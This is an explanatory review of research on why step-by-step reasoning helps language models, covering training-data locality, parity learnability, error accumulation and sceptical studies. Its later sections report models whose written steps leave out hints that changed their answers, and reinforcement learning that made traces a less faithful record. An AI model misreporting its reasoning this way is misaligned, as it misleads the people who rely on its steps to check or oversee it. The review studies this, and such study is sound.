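Prystawski and colleagues tested transformers on artificial data. They generated 100 Bayes nets, each with 100 variables and 100 randomly placed arrows, and chose the probability tables to make most dependencies fairly strong. In each net, they found the 50 pairs of non-adjacent variables that carried the most information about each other and randomly held out 25, so that the two variables in a held-out pair never appeared together in training. They kept the ten nets whose held-out pairs were most strongly related. With weak dependencies, a variable's overall rate would already have been close to the right answer,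 so intermediate steps could not have improved on it much.

The training data for each net was a million samples written as text, with lines such as "X42=1" in random order. In the local condition, a sample contained a randomly chosen variable and the variables within a random distance of it, with each variable left out 20% of the time. The distances followed either a geometric or a Zipf distribution, both of which favour small neighbourhoods.

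Prystawski and colleagues used two control conditions. In the wrongly local condition, the values came from the right net but the neighbourhoods came from a different one, so the variables that appeared together often had little to do with each other. In the fully observed condition, each sample contained every variable except one from each held-out pair. They trained the main model, which had 10 layers and about 33 million parameters, from scratch on 922 million tokens for each net and condition. The held-out pairs gave 1,000 probabilities to estimate in each condition.

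With local data, both scaffolded and free generation were significantly more accurate on held-out pairs than direct prediction. Prystawski and colleagues also had the model fill in the same number of irrelevant variables, and this did no better than answering directly, so extra tokens alone do not account for the gain. With fully observed data, free generation did not substantially improve accuracy.

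The table gives mean squared distances, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. The first column of figures shows how far direct estimates were from the true values for strongly related pairs that were not held out. The other two columns show how far estimates for held-out pairs were from the target's overall rate, so zero would mean the model always gave that rate.

| Training data | Direct, from truth, pairs not held out | Direct, from overall rate, held-out pairs | Free generation, from overall rate, held-out pairs |
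|---|---|---|---|
| Local, geometric | 0.004 [0.003, 0.005] | 0.115 [0.108, 0.124] | 0.124 [0.117, 0.132] |
| Local, Zipf | 0.003 [0.003, 0.004] | 0.116 [0.107, 0.124] | 0.127 [0.120, 0.135] |
| Wrongly local, geometric | 0.052 [0.045, 0.059] | 0.029 [0.025, 0.033] | 0.049 [0.044, 0.055] |
| Wrongly local, Zipf | 0.056 [0.049, 0.063] | 0.022 [0.019, 0.025] | 0.042 [0.037, 0.048] |
| Fully observed | 0.013 [0.010, 0.016] | 0.086 [0.079, 0.093] | 0.123 [0.115, 0.132] |

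With local data, direct prediction was almost perfect for pairs that could appear together, so the network could produce such answers in a single pass once it had suitable examples. The reasoning gap was also about the same in networks with 3, 5, 10 and 12 layers, which is hard to explain if the gap comes from having too few layers.

The held-out figures fit the simple explanation less well. Models trained on wrongly local data gave estimates fairly close to the overall rates, but models trained on local data did not. The direct estimates from the models trained on local data were almost as far from those rates as their chained estimates, though less accurate. These models had apparently learned something about variables they had never seen together, which neither the theorem nor the three-variable example allows for.

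In free generation, models trained on local data wrote a d-separating set of variables 70% of the time, compared with 34% for models trained on wrongly local data. Models trained on fully observed data did so 69% of the time, probably because they wrote so many variables. A complete d-separating set was not essential, since models trained on local data were about as accurate in free generation as in scaffolded generation.

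Local data also reduced the amount of training needed. When Prystawski and colleagues trained a model on complete samples with no pairs held out, direct prediction took about 650 million tokens to match the accuracy that free generation reached after about 200 million tokens of local data. With more training, direct prediction from complete data could become even more accurate.

Prystawski and colleagues say their results apply best to models that write steps without worked examples in the prompt. They also note that their artificial worlds contain only simple facts, with none of the abstract principles that people use in reasoning. Nor does their theory explain why transformers tend towards overall rates for unseen pairs.

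### Facts that do not appear together in real text

*Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (Yang, Kassner and colleagues, 2024) reports the closest test on natural text. It uses 7,232 questions that each join two facts, such as which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year a certain person was born. The first and last items of each question, here the person and the country, never appeared in the same document in a collection of about 4.8 billion. That collection stood in for the models' training data, which companies rarely publish. On questions where OpenAI's GPT-4o knew both facts, it was correct 7.6% of the time without intermediate steps and 92.8% of the time with them.

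Averaged across models, direct accuracy was about three times as high on similar questions that Yang and colleagues had not filtered. Locality predicts this, but they had also left in any questions that a model could guess, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of appearing together.

Questions whose middle fact was a country go against the prediction. GPT-4o answered 84.5% of them correctly without steps, compared with 5.7% when the middle fact was a year. There were at most 166 country questions, but the difference is too large to be chance. Yang and colleagues suggest that training text may more often present facts about countries together or already combined. Even so, the first and last items had probably never appeared together, and the model connected them without writing any steps. The researchers could fully check whether the items had appeared together for OLMo 7B, a small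 model with public training data. It knew both facts in 110 suitable cases, and in 13 of them it gave the right direct answer at some point in training.

In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) wrote biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with a friend and an enemy, so that they could control all the training data. For some of the people, the training text also contained combined facts, such as the birthday of a person's friend. Small models learned to directly answer up to 76% of new questions of this kind about those people. For people whose facts had only appeared separately, the models directly answered just 1 to 2% in every condition, although in the best case they got 97% of the single facts right.

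But it was not enough for the two facts to appear together. When the combined text always named the friend as well as giving the friend's birthday, direct accuracy stayed at 2%, even for the people described in that text. Direct accuracy rose to 54% with ordinary-language text that left out the friend's name. When the name is present, the model can use it to predict the birthday, so it gets no practice at predicting the birthday without it. Prystawski and colleagues left out variables at random, which may have given their models that practice. In a related result, *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models* (2024) reports that models that had learned facts mainly as words that occur together could answer simple questions about them but failed at reasoning tasks that used the same facts.

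### Finding the right steps

A model that has learned every link still has to choose which links to follow. Yin and Wang (2025) built on the Bayes-net design in *Are Transformers Able to Reason by Connecting Separated Knowledge in Training Data?* They trained small transformers on short pieces of longer chains, mixed with irrelevant variables, then tested whether the models could write out a complete chain. With no worked example in the prompt, the models computed nearly every value correctly when given the preceding steps, but almost never named the right variables in the right order. One worked example was usually enough to fix this, even though no such complete chain had appeared in training. The worked example helped the models do well only when the training pieces were at least about 0.3 times as long as the full chain. Yin and Wang caution that their conclusions may not apply directly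 to models trained on natural language.

Larger models can also give inadequate responses in which every step is sound. *Locally Sound, Globally Insufficient* (2026) counts 145 such responses to multi-step questions, compared with 539 that contained at least one unsound step. Most of the 145 either departed from the reasoning the question required or gave an answer that did not follow from the steps.

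Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Reasoning Data in Pretraining*, asked whether practice at joining some facts carries over to others. Their models saw every fact on its own but only some facts inside worked chains, and the test chains each needed at least one fact from outside the worked chains. A mixture of single facts and worked chains gave better results than either alone, both in an artificial world and in questions about relationships between people written in ordinary language. For a simplified model, they derived the best weight for single facts, at leading order, as

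β = 1 / (2 − z + √(z² − z + 1)), with z = L(1 − q)

where L is the number of steps and q the share of facts that never appear in worked chains. With half the facts left out, β is 0.50 for two steps and 0.58 for four, so longer chains call for more training on single facts.

This suggests that a model needs some examples of joining facts, as well as the separate facts themselves. The models in the Bayes-net experiments saw no worked chains, but their training samples listed whole neighbourhoods of related variables, which look much like chains. *Understanding Reasoning Ability of Language Models* (2024) treats locality as a rival to its own explanation, which is that training text already contains paths of reasoning, but the Bayes-net data fit both explanations.

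### From facts to school mathematics

The locality explanation best fits questions that combine facts from different documents. It does not predict gains on every factual question, because the training text states many of the answers outright. That may be why Kojima and colleagues found no reliable benefit on two sets of commonsense questions.

This view must be broadened to cover word problems, because the cafeteria problem does not join two facts about apples from separate documents. However, a model will have met 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9 many times in training, and probably never the whole problem with its answer. In *The Signal is in the Steps*, Just, Ko and Jia (2025) found a similar pattern in long solutions to competition mathematics. They compared solutions to new problems with the training solutions, using a similarity score with a maximum of 1. Individual steps had an average similarity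 of 0.935 to their closest match, and whole solutions averaged 0.760. We would expect some difference, because short passages are easier to match than long ones.

Just and colleagues also used the idea to choose training data. They scored each step of a candidate solution by the probability a model assigned to it given the problem and only the few steps before it. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on the solutions with the best scores averaged 72.6% on seven mathematics tests, compared with 63.2% when they chose solutions by scoring each one as a whole. This is good evidence that models learn reasoning largely in short, reusable pieces, although the experiment did not compare answers with and without steps.

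*What Does Chain-of-Thought Contribute at Probe Time?* (2026) presents evidence against the idea that steps work as a chain. When models received ready-made reasoning with its text shuffled, much of the benefit remained as long as short runs of about three words stayed intact. Wikipedia text on the same topic gave almost no benefit. If each step mattered only as a bridge to the next, shuffling should have removed more of the benefit. But the reasoning these models read already contained every intermediate result, whereas a model that writes its own steps has to produce "Paris" before it can use that answer to recall the climate.

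## The view that steps make a task easier to learn

Locality explains failures in which a question never appears next to its answer in the training text. On some tasks, however, a model can train on millions of questions with correct answers and still not learn to answer directly, while the same network learns quickly from examples that also show the working. The learnability view holds that weights that would give the direct answer exist but training does not find them, and that intermediate steps help mainly by making the task easier to learn.

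To test this, researchers need a task that one pass can certainly compute but that training struggles to learn. Most of them use parity.

### A hidden set of bits

The input is a string of n zeros and ones. The answer depends on k fixed positions, which the learner isn't told. It is 1 if those positions contain an odd number of ones and 0 otherwise. The learner has to work out the positions from examples. With n = 64 and k = 32, there are about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ possible sets of positions.

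The intermediate steps are the running results. If the hidden bits are 1, 0, 1, 1, the running results are 1, 1, 0, 1, and the last is the answer. Each result after the first depends on just two values, the previous result and one new bit. It is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match.

Wen, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *From Sparse Dependence to Sparse Attention*, proved that a simplified one-layer transformer can compute such a parity in a single pass, for values of k somewhat smaller than n. Attention can average the hidden bits, which gives the number of ones divided by k, and the rest of the layer can use that average to determine whether the number of ones is odd or even. This takes about log n bits of precision, which is not a limitation at the lengths in these experiments, so expressivity alone cannot explain a gain from steps on parity.

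### Why answers alone teach so little

In a parity task, finding only some of the hidden bits does not improve a model's accuracy. A model that has found 31 of the 32 still guesses right only half the time, because the missing bit is as likely to change the answer as not.

This leaves gradient training, which adjusts the weights in whatever direction reduces the error, with almost nothing to follow. Write the answer y as +1 or −1 and the model's output as f. For the average squared error, the gradient is

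2 × average(f ∇f) − 2 × average(y ∇f)

where ∇f describes how the output changes as the weights change. Only the second term depends on which bits are hidden. It measures how well ∇f correlates with the correct parity function. Any two different parity functions are uncorrelated, so the squared correlations of ∇f with all of them add up to at most G², the average squared size of ∇f. With 1.8 × 10¹⁸ candidates, the typical correlation with the correct one is less than a billionth of G. Chance variation in a sample of 100,000 examples is about 0.3% of G, which is millions of times larger.

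Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, extended this 2017 argument by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues to training on a finite sample. Their proof allows a small worst-case error in each gradient. They also note that Gaussian elimination finds the hidden bits from roughly n examples in about n³ operations. The examples therefore contain enough information to identify those bits. Gaussian elimination compares examples with one another, whereas gradient training in this setting uses only an average over them.

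Wen and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from limits on memory. They proved that if a network has too few weights to retain information about many examples at once, and training goes through the data a fixed number of times, it needs a number of examples exponential in k. More passes do help. With 20 bits, 6 of them hidden, and 10,000 examples, nearly all their transformers learned parity from answers alone within 1,000 passes, compared with five passes when trained with steps. This is good evidence that the networks could represent the direct solution and that the difficulty was in finding it.

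### How written steps reveal the hidden bits

Now suppose the training examples include the running results. If the last result was 0, the next one equals the next hidden bit, and if it was 1, the next one is the opposite of that bit. Once the last result is known, a single input position predicts the next token perfectly and all the others are useless. Wen and colleagues call this sparse dependence, and their proof follows its effect on a one-layer transformer through three phases:

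1. At first, attention spreads evenly over all earlier positions. The feedforward part of the layer, which processes the result of attention, starts to give weight to the hidden bit because that is the only one correlated with the next token. If the examples show only answers and k is more than 1, no single bit correlates with the target and this phase finds nothing.
2. Attention to the hidden bit now reduces the error more than attention to any other position, so training strengthens it until nearly all the attention falls there.
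3. The feedforward part then only has to learn whether two bits match.

This takes roughly n examples. In experiments with 100 input bits, training from answers alone used up its budget of examples once there were four hidden bits. With steps, a one-layer model learned the task even when the answer depended on all 100 bits.

Wen and colleagues looked for the same pattern in school mathematics. Attention in an existing 7-billion-parameter model was more concentrated when the model was given GSM8K questions with worked solutions than with final answers only. This is weak support, because their measure takes the most concentrated point in each text, and a longer text has more chances to contain a highly concentrated point.

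### From parity to other tasks

Wies, Levine and Shashua (2022), in *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks*, were the first to prove that intermediate steps can make an unlearnable problem learnable for a neural network. They studied a simple recurrent network, an older design that reads its input one token at a time, and also ran experiments with transformers. A standard-size transformer trained on answers alone had not learned 32-bit parity after more than 2 million training steps, but it learned the task easily when trained with intermediate results.

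Their theorem covers parity and every other function in P. A circuit of polynomial size can compute any such function, and each gate depends on only a few earlier values. If the training examples list the output of every gate, the network can learn the whole function in polynomial time. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, P contains functions that no efficient learning algorithm can predict noticeably better than chance without those outputs. Cryptographers design such functions to be easy to compute with a secret key and to look random to anyone without it.

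*Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners* (Malach, 2023) considers even simpler networks, which choose each token by comparing weighted sums of the preceding ones. Such a model cannot tell directly whether two bits a and b differ, but it can first write c, which is 1 only if both are 1, and then check whether a + b − 2c is above one half. Given enough written steps, these linear models can learn any function that a computer can compute efficiently. The steps extend expressivity, but they help learning because each prediction stays within a class of rules that is easy to learn.

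Malach also counts how many intermediate tokens a task requires, which he calls its length complexity. A linear model needs only about log n well-chosen tokens to compute the parity of n bits. If each token may instead be the parity of up to k earlier bits, about n/k tokens are enough. A larger k shortens the chain but makes each step harder to learn, and the training time for common methods grows roughly as (n/k)ᵏ.

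In *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought*, Joshi, Vardi and colleagues (2025) studied how many examples a learner needs to learn an unknown rule that is applied T times, as a language model applies the same weights to every token. They measure the variety of possible rules by the VC dimension D, the largest number of inputs on which the rules can produce every possible pattern of zeros and ones. The table lists three parity results, from Wies and colleagues, Kim and Suzuki, and Wen and colleagues, followed by this result.

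| Learner | From answers alone | With correct steps |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network, half the bits hidden | Number of updates exponential in n | Number of updates polynomial in n |
| One-layer transformer | With exponentially many examples, no polynomial number of updates is enough | One update, with slightly more than n² examples |
| One-layer transformer with limited memory | Number of examples exponential in k | Roughly n examples |
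| Any rule of VC dimension D, applied T times | Up to about D × T examples | About D × log T examples |

In *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging*, Altabaa, Lafferty and Montasser (2026) removed the factor log T from the last row by training several models on random resamples of the data and choosing each token by a vote among them. With this method, a learner trained on correct steps needs no more examples to learn a long chain than to learn a single token.

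The last row needs a qualification. Joshi and colleagues show that if there are finitely many possible rules, say N, then about log N examples are enough, with or without steps. For parity, this is at most about n examples, which is consistent with Gaussian elimination. Steps mainly reduce the computation needed for learning. Each written token is a separate training example, so a learner that can efficiently fit single tokens can also efficiently fit whole chains. There is no such guarantee for a learner that sees only final answers.

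### The globality barrier

Parity is an extreme case. In a school word problem, a partly correct method earns some credit, because larger numbers in the question often go with larger answers. In *How Far Can Transformers Reason?*, Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2024) proposed measuring how closely a task resembles parity in this respect by its globality degree. This is the smallest number of input tokens that carry usable information about the answer when the learner also knows how often each token occurs in the whole input. Information is usable if it shrinks no faster than some fixed power of 1/n as the input length n grows.

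The globality degree of parity over k hidden bits is k, as long as k is at most half the input length. This doesn't hold for the parity of an entire string, because the number of ones determines that parity. This fits the result of Li and colleagues, whose one-layer transformer learned whole-string parity directly.

In another example, links form either one loop of 2n points or two loops of n points each, and the model must decide whether two marked points are connected. Any n − 1 links look the same in both cases, so the globality degree is at least n. A transformer with 10 million parameters failed to learn this task from answers within 100,000 training iterations once n reached 7.

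Abbe and colleagues conjecture that a transformer with random initial weights can efficiently learn to beat chance only if the task's globality degree stays constant as inputs grow. They proved this barrier for one variant of the loop task, under technical assumptions about training. Intermediate steps avoid the barrier when each step has a low globality degree. The degree is 2 for parity if the model writes out running results, and 3 for the loop task if it writes out the path from one marked point.

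Low globality did not guarantee that a model learned a general method. Models trained on paths of six links wrote perfect paths of that length but failed on paths of twelve. Abbe and colleagues then used an inductive scratchpad, which restricts attention so that each new step can use only the question and the latest state. Models with this scratchpad also succeeded on the longer paths. With the same approach, models trained on addition with up to 10 digits generalized to 18 digits, and models trained on parity with 30 bits generalized to between 50 and 55.

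### Errors along the chain

During training, the model is usually given the correct earlier steps rather than its own, a practice called teacher forcing. When it answers a new question, it has to build on its own steps. Wies and colleagues showed that the chance of a wrong final answer is at most the sum of the steps' error rates, each measured with the earlier steps correct.

That bound helps only when the individual steps are already reliable, and training a model on chains it writes itself can prevent the steps from becoming reliable. Kim and Suzuki trained models on parity with 64 bits, 32 of them hidden. A model that wrote its own chains during training improved at the steps, but its answers never beat chance, even though the training graded every step. It succeeded when they added a filter that blanked out later steps until the earlier ones carried useful information. Teacher forcing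 also solved the problem.

Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On the Cost and Benefit of Chain of Thought*, distinguish two effects of steps. Steps help by replacing an unfamiliar question with familiar ones. A model trained only on single-digit products, multiplication by 10 and addition can still find 7 × 26 through 7 × 2 = 14, 14 × 10 = 140, 7 × 6 = 42 and 140 + 42 = 182. The drawback is that a wrong answer at one step changes the questions that follow.

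How fast this cost grows depends on two sensitivities. One, φ, is how much the model's answer can change when the question changes slightly. The other, δ, is how much the next question can change when earlier questions and answers do. In the simplest case, the worst possible amplification of an error over K steps is

1 + φδ + (φδ)² + … + (φδ)ᴷ⁻²

For ten steps, this is about 2 when φδ is 0.5, 9 when it is 1, and 511 when it is 2. If neither sensitivity has a limit, a model that is almost exactly right on every question can still be arbitrarily far from the correct answer at the end. Such limits suit numerical estimates better than text, where changing one digit or a "not" can produce a completely different question.

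Takanami and Pehlevan calculate in two papers when additional steps help. In both, a simple attention model receives example data points and repeatedly updates its estimate of the unknown coefficients of a linear equation. *An Asymptotic Theory of Chain-of-Thought in In-Context Learning* (Takanami and Pehlevan, 2026) considers a model that learned to estimate the coefficients in a single step and then applies the same update repeatedly. Each application multiplies the remaining error by a matrix. More steps help if the matrix shrinks errors in every direction, but eventually do harm if it enlarges them in any direction. When the prompt contains fewer data points than there are unknowns, even a stable process stops improving before the error reaches zero, because the data do not determine the answer.

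Whether longer reasoning eventually makes the estimate worse depends on how varied the training was. For noise-free data with twice as many points as unknowns, the paper's formula shows that avoiding this requires more than 3.5 training tasks per unknown coefficient.

In *How Does Chain-of-Thought Supervision Teach Models to Reason?* (Takanami and Pehlevan, 2026), the model trains on short sequences of correct steps and then has to continue past their length. With enough data, it learns the exact rule and can continue correctly. If there are at least as many data points as unknowns, "enough" means that the number of training tasks, multiplied by the number of steps per task minus one, is greater than the number of unknowns. For 1,000 unknowns, that is just over 1,000 tasks with two steps each, or just over 100 tasks with eleven steps each.

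With less training data, each step may add an error that later steps don't correct, so the squared error grows with the square of the number of steps. Alternatively, each step may magnify existing errors, so the squared error grows exponentially. When prompts contain few data points, more training on steps can at first make long chains worse.

### Models that found their own steps

Most of these theorems compare training on answers with training on correct steps. Cobbe and colleagues make the same kind of comparison with fine-tuning. Prompting experiments instead compare two ways of using the same weights, and Malach explicitly excludes them from his theory.

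The theorems can explain a gain from prompting only if we also assume that ordinary training text contains enough worked steps to teach the individual operations. A model could then have learned to perform each step without having learned to answer in one go, and a prompt such as "Let's think step by step" would lead it to use the steps it had learned. This is close to the benefit that Zhang and colleagues describe, and it overlaps with the locality explanation.

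The training text may not need to contain complete chains of steps. *How Transformers Learn Regular Language Recognition* (2025) describes a one-layer transformer trained only on an easier task, equivalent to checking whether the first and last symbols of a string match. By applying this check repeatedly and feeding each result back in, the transformer computed the parity of a whole string without further training. However, the researchers designed the procedure for chaining the checks. Zhang and colleagues likewise assume that a suitable way to break up the question is available. Neither result explains how a prompted model chooses its own steps.

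Reinforcement learning is a harder case, because it usually grades only the final answer. Abbe and colleagues proved that a scratchpad does not overcome the globality barrier on their loop task if training is based only on the final answer. The reason is easy to see on parity, where a chain that omits one hidden bit earns the same average reward as a random guess, so the reward does not indicate which steps to keep.

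Their theorem assumes random initial weights, but developers of reasoning models start from a model already trained on a great deal of worked reasoning. If such a model writes a correct chain once in a thousand attempts, and wrong chains rarely reach the right answer by luck, reinforcement learning can strengthen the correct chains. The learnability view therefore predicts that rewarding final answers will work well only where earlier training has made useful steps reasonably likely.

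## The view that the form of the steps matters more than their meaning

Reinforcement learning that rewards only the final answer does not directly require the steps before it to be correct, or even relevant. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) argue in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* that researchers should therefore stop describing these steps as reasoning or thinking. In their view, a model may write text that makes the question more similar to what it saw in training, and readers then mistake that text for an explanation of the answer.

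They accept that steps raise accuracy, and they do not claim that steps are always meaningless. Their claim is that steps need not mean anything to a human reader. Where steps do look like human working, this may only be because the training text contains so much of it. As a speculative alternative, they suggest treating steps as an addition A to the question Q that makes a correct answer more likely:

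P(correct answer | Q and A) > P(correct answer | Q)

This puts no condition on the content of A, which could be a correct intermediate result or a string of nonsense that happened to work.

Kambhampati and colleagues also question the "aha" that DeepSeek's R1 sometimes wrote partway through a problem, which DeepSeek presented as a striking moment in training. They object that the next forward pass differs from the previous one only by a single extra token in its input. This is a good reason to doubt that the word marks a sudden insight. But a model's intermediate results also reach later passes as extra tokens, so the argument cannot show that the steps contribute nothing to the answer.

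### Invalid worked examples

The earliest evidence for the sceptical view came from experiments that altered prompts. *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Wang, Min and colleagues, 2022) rewrote the worked examples so that the working no longer justified the answer. In one example, Leah has 32 chocolates, her sister has 42, and they eat 35. The valid working adds 32 and 42, then subtracts 35 to get 39. The invalid version subtracts 32 from 42 to get 10, adds 35 to get 45, then subtracts an unexplained 6 to reach 39.

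The table shows the accuracy of a GPT-3 model on 800 GSM8K problems, in per cent.

| Worked examples in the prompt | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Answers only | 15.4 |
| Valid working | 48.5 |
| Invalid working on the right topic | 39.5 |
| Valid working with its parts shuffled | 23.1 |
| Working about different things and numbers | 11.0 |

Examples with invalid reasoning produced about 73% of the gain that valid examples did, but the model did not copy the bad logic. Wang and colleagues read its output and found that almost all its correct answers came from valid steps. The examples seem to have shown the model what kind of text to write, while the ability to write valid steps came from earlier training. This fits Kojima and colleagues' finding that a model can do well with no examples.

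The last row suggests that the content of the model's own steps does matter. When given irrelevant examples, the model wrote irrelevant steps for 15 of the 20 problems that Wang and colleagues checked, and its accuracy fell below the answers-only score. The irrelevant examples also gave wrong final answers, which may have contributed to the drop.

### Traces from the wrong maze

Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, ran a stronger test by changing the steps that models learn to write. They trained transformers with about 380 million parameters to find paths through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. Each of the 500,000 training examples contained a maze, a trace of the A* search algorithm, and a correct path. A* repeatedly explores the cell with the lowest total of distance travelled and estimated distance remaining. Because the trace records each operation in a fixed format,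 a program can check whether it is a valid search of the maze.

For a second set of models, Valmeekam and colleagues swapped the traces between mazes but kept each maze's correct path. On mazes without loops, models trained on paths alone solved 10.0%, models trained on correct traces solved 79.9%, and models trained on swapped traces solved 83.3%. When both training and testing used cave-like mazes with loops, models trained on correct traces solved 56.2% and models trained on swapped traces solved 89.1%. The models trained on swapped traces never wrote a valid trace.

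Kambhampati and colleagues report a similar result when they fine-tuned existing models to answer questions. The models were more accurate after training on incorrect steps with correct answers than after training on correct steps.

These results are the strongest evidence for the sceptical view, because a trace from another maze cannot contain intermediate results for the current one, so the benefit must come from something else. The extra tokens give the model more forward passes, in which it may do useful computation without writing down the results. Researchers have also tested this possibility with filler tokens. Swapped traces may also make the task easier to learn, because they come from real searches and still show which cells are neighbours and how distances change. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

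It also does not show that models ignore correct traces. When Valmeekam and colleagues mixed correct and swapped traces in training, accuracy fell at first and recovered as the share of swapped traces grew. They conclude that consistency matters more than correctness. But if models ignored the content of both kinds of trace, mixing them should have done little harm. The drop in accuracy may mean that models trained on correct traces had learned to rely on them.

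The link between valid traces and correct paths was strong on familiar mazes and weaker elsewhere. The model trained on mazes without loops produced a valid trace for 97.7% of the new mazes of that type that it solved. A model trained on fewer examples, and tested on mazes that needed longer searches than any in its training, did so for 51.8% of the mazes it solved. The check is strict, since a single wrong operation makes even a long trace invalid.

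In one case, reinforcement learning raised the accuracy of a model trained on correct traces of cave-like mazes from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of its correct paths that followed a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. Rewarding correct answers can therefore make the steps a less accurate record of a search, even when the model was first trained on accurate ones.

### Familiar and unfamiliar tasks

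If steps work by reproducing familiar patterns, they should fail when a task departs from the training data. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, tested this with two operations on short strings of letters. One replaces each letter with the letter 13 places along in the alphabet, so ABCD becomes NOPQ. The other moves the first letter to the end, so ABCD becomes BCDA. The models learned to apply two operations in a row and write the intermediate string.

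On combinations included in training, the models got the whole chain right every time. But when two shifts in a row was the only combination left out of training, they solved only 0.01% of those problems. They wrote the intermediate steps correctly and then gave the wrong answer. Models trained on strings of four letters also failed on strings of three or five. Fine-tuned models with 8 and 14 billion parameters showed similar trends.

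Zhao and colleagues conclude that apparent reasoning can be a "mirage" produced by patterns in the training data. But their training data had only two operations and at most three combinations, which did little to make the models learn a general rule. By contrast, Yin and Wang's small transformers could build new chains from familiar pieces once the prompt contained a worked example. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, models quickly learned the missing combination once it made up about 0.015% of the fine-tuning data.

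Some of the errors counted as unfaithful reasoning are less serious than they sound. In these cases, the question involves two operations that give the same result in either order. Models trained on one order used it when the question asked for the other, and always got the right answer. They had not followed the instructions, but their steps were a valid way to compute the result.

Zhao and colleagues also give a theorem. If B is the largest possible loss on one example, and Δ measures how far the test distribution is from the training distribution on a scale from 0 to 1, then with high probability

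test loss ≤ training loss + 2BΔ + a term that shrinks with more training data

This bound limits how badly a model can do when the distributions are close, but it does not imply that a model will fail when they are far apart. Once Δ reaches one half, the bound is at least B, which the loss can never exceed anyway. The theorem applies equally to models that answer directly, so it cannot explain what the steps contribute.

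*The Riddle Riddle* (2026) reports that nine recent models responded to how a problem looked instead of what it required. All nine had extended reasoning turned off, so the result does not show whether reasoning would have corrected the mistake.

### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

*The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) brought the sceptical case to a wide audience. In it, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tested reasoning models on four puzzles whose size they could vary. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With N disks, this takes at least 2ᴺ − 1 moves. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents must cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there.

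"The Illusion of Thinking" compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking, and DeepSeek's R1 with its non-reasoning counterpart V3. Models without long reasoning did as well or better on the easiest puzzles. Reasoning models did better at medium difficulty, and all the models failed on the hardest puzzles. Near the point of failure, reasoning models began to write less, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the solution algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi or a checkers puzzle did not noticeably delay the failure.

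*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a comment written mostly by Claude Opus, objects that some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution, because a boat for three people can't carry six or more pairs across under the rules. It also argues that models cut their Tower of Hanoi answers short because the full list of moves was so long. When Lawsen asked for a short program to print the moves for 15 disks, several models did very well, although there were too few trials for a reliable estimate.

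Shojaee and colleagues revised their paper to remove the unsolvable river-crossing puzzles and the largest Tower of Hanoi puzzles, but they defended their main conclusion. With eight disks, models typically made their first error around move 40 of 255, long before reaching any output limit. Lawsen agrees, in a revised calculation, that the limits would allow 12 or 13 disks.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated both puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. It reliably got 100 pairs across the river in a four-person boat. It also had little trouble with a two-person boat, which can get at most three pairs across, although most of the models Apple tested had failed with three. It still struggled with the Tower of Hanoi at about eight disks or more, even when the researchers asked for only a few moves at a time.

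Asking for fewer moves at a time shortens each answer, but the model must still get every move right. If it makes each move correctly 99% of the time, it will solve 73% of puzzles with five disks, 8% with eight and almost none with ten. Small, independent errors can therefore look like a sudden collapse. They don't fully explain the failures, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet got past move 100 with ten disks but failed before move 50 with twelve.

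The experiments are good evidence that the reasoning models of early 2025 were unreliable at long, exact procedures. They are much weaker evidence that steps help because of their form, since a model that uses its intermediate results will also fail when one of them is wrong. Steps still help newer models a lot on hard puzzles. In *Pencil Puzzle Bench* (2026), a collection of logic puzzles, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 27.3% with extended thinking and almost none without it.

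### Influences that the steps leave out

Other evidence comes from steps that omit what influenced the answer. In April 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic reported that when a hint in the prompt changed a reasoning model's answer, the model's steps often did not mention the hint. Researchers call such steps unfaithful.

*Lie to Me* (2026) found the same problem in reasoning models with openly available weights. Models acknowledged hints based on an earlier answer 35.5% of the time and hints based on an expert's opinion 53.9% of the time. They were more likely to acknowledge two kinds of hints that involved breaking rules, at 77.7% and 79.4%. The most and least faithful models differed by 50 percentage points. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that reasoning models mention such influences significantly more often than other models do, so training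 models to reason may have helped.

When a model uses a hint without mentioning it, the written steps are an incomplete account of how it reached the answer, but they may still have affected that answer. The model might use the hint to choose a method, then depend on the written results to carry that method out. Hints are also a special case because the model may be able to get from the hint to the answer without writing anything. If a calculation is too long for one forward pass, the model has to carry some of its results in the text, although not necessarily in words that a reader would understand.

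Unfaithful steps can still mislead people. Kambhampati and colleagues describe an experiment in which people could not check a model's answers themselves. Seeing the steps, or a summary of them, made people more likely to accept wrong answers.

### What new mathematics rules out

Soon after Apple's paper appeared, reasoning models won gold medals at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Quanta Magazine reports that in May 2026 a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI solved a famous open research problem in one attempt. The training data could not have contained the solution to an open problem, so the model cannot have simply repeated it. Text that merely looks like a proof also fails if one essential step is wrong.

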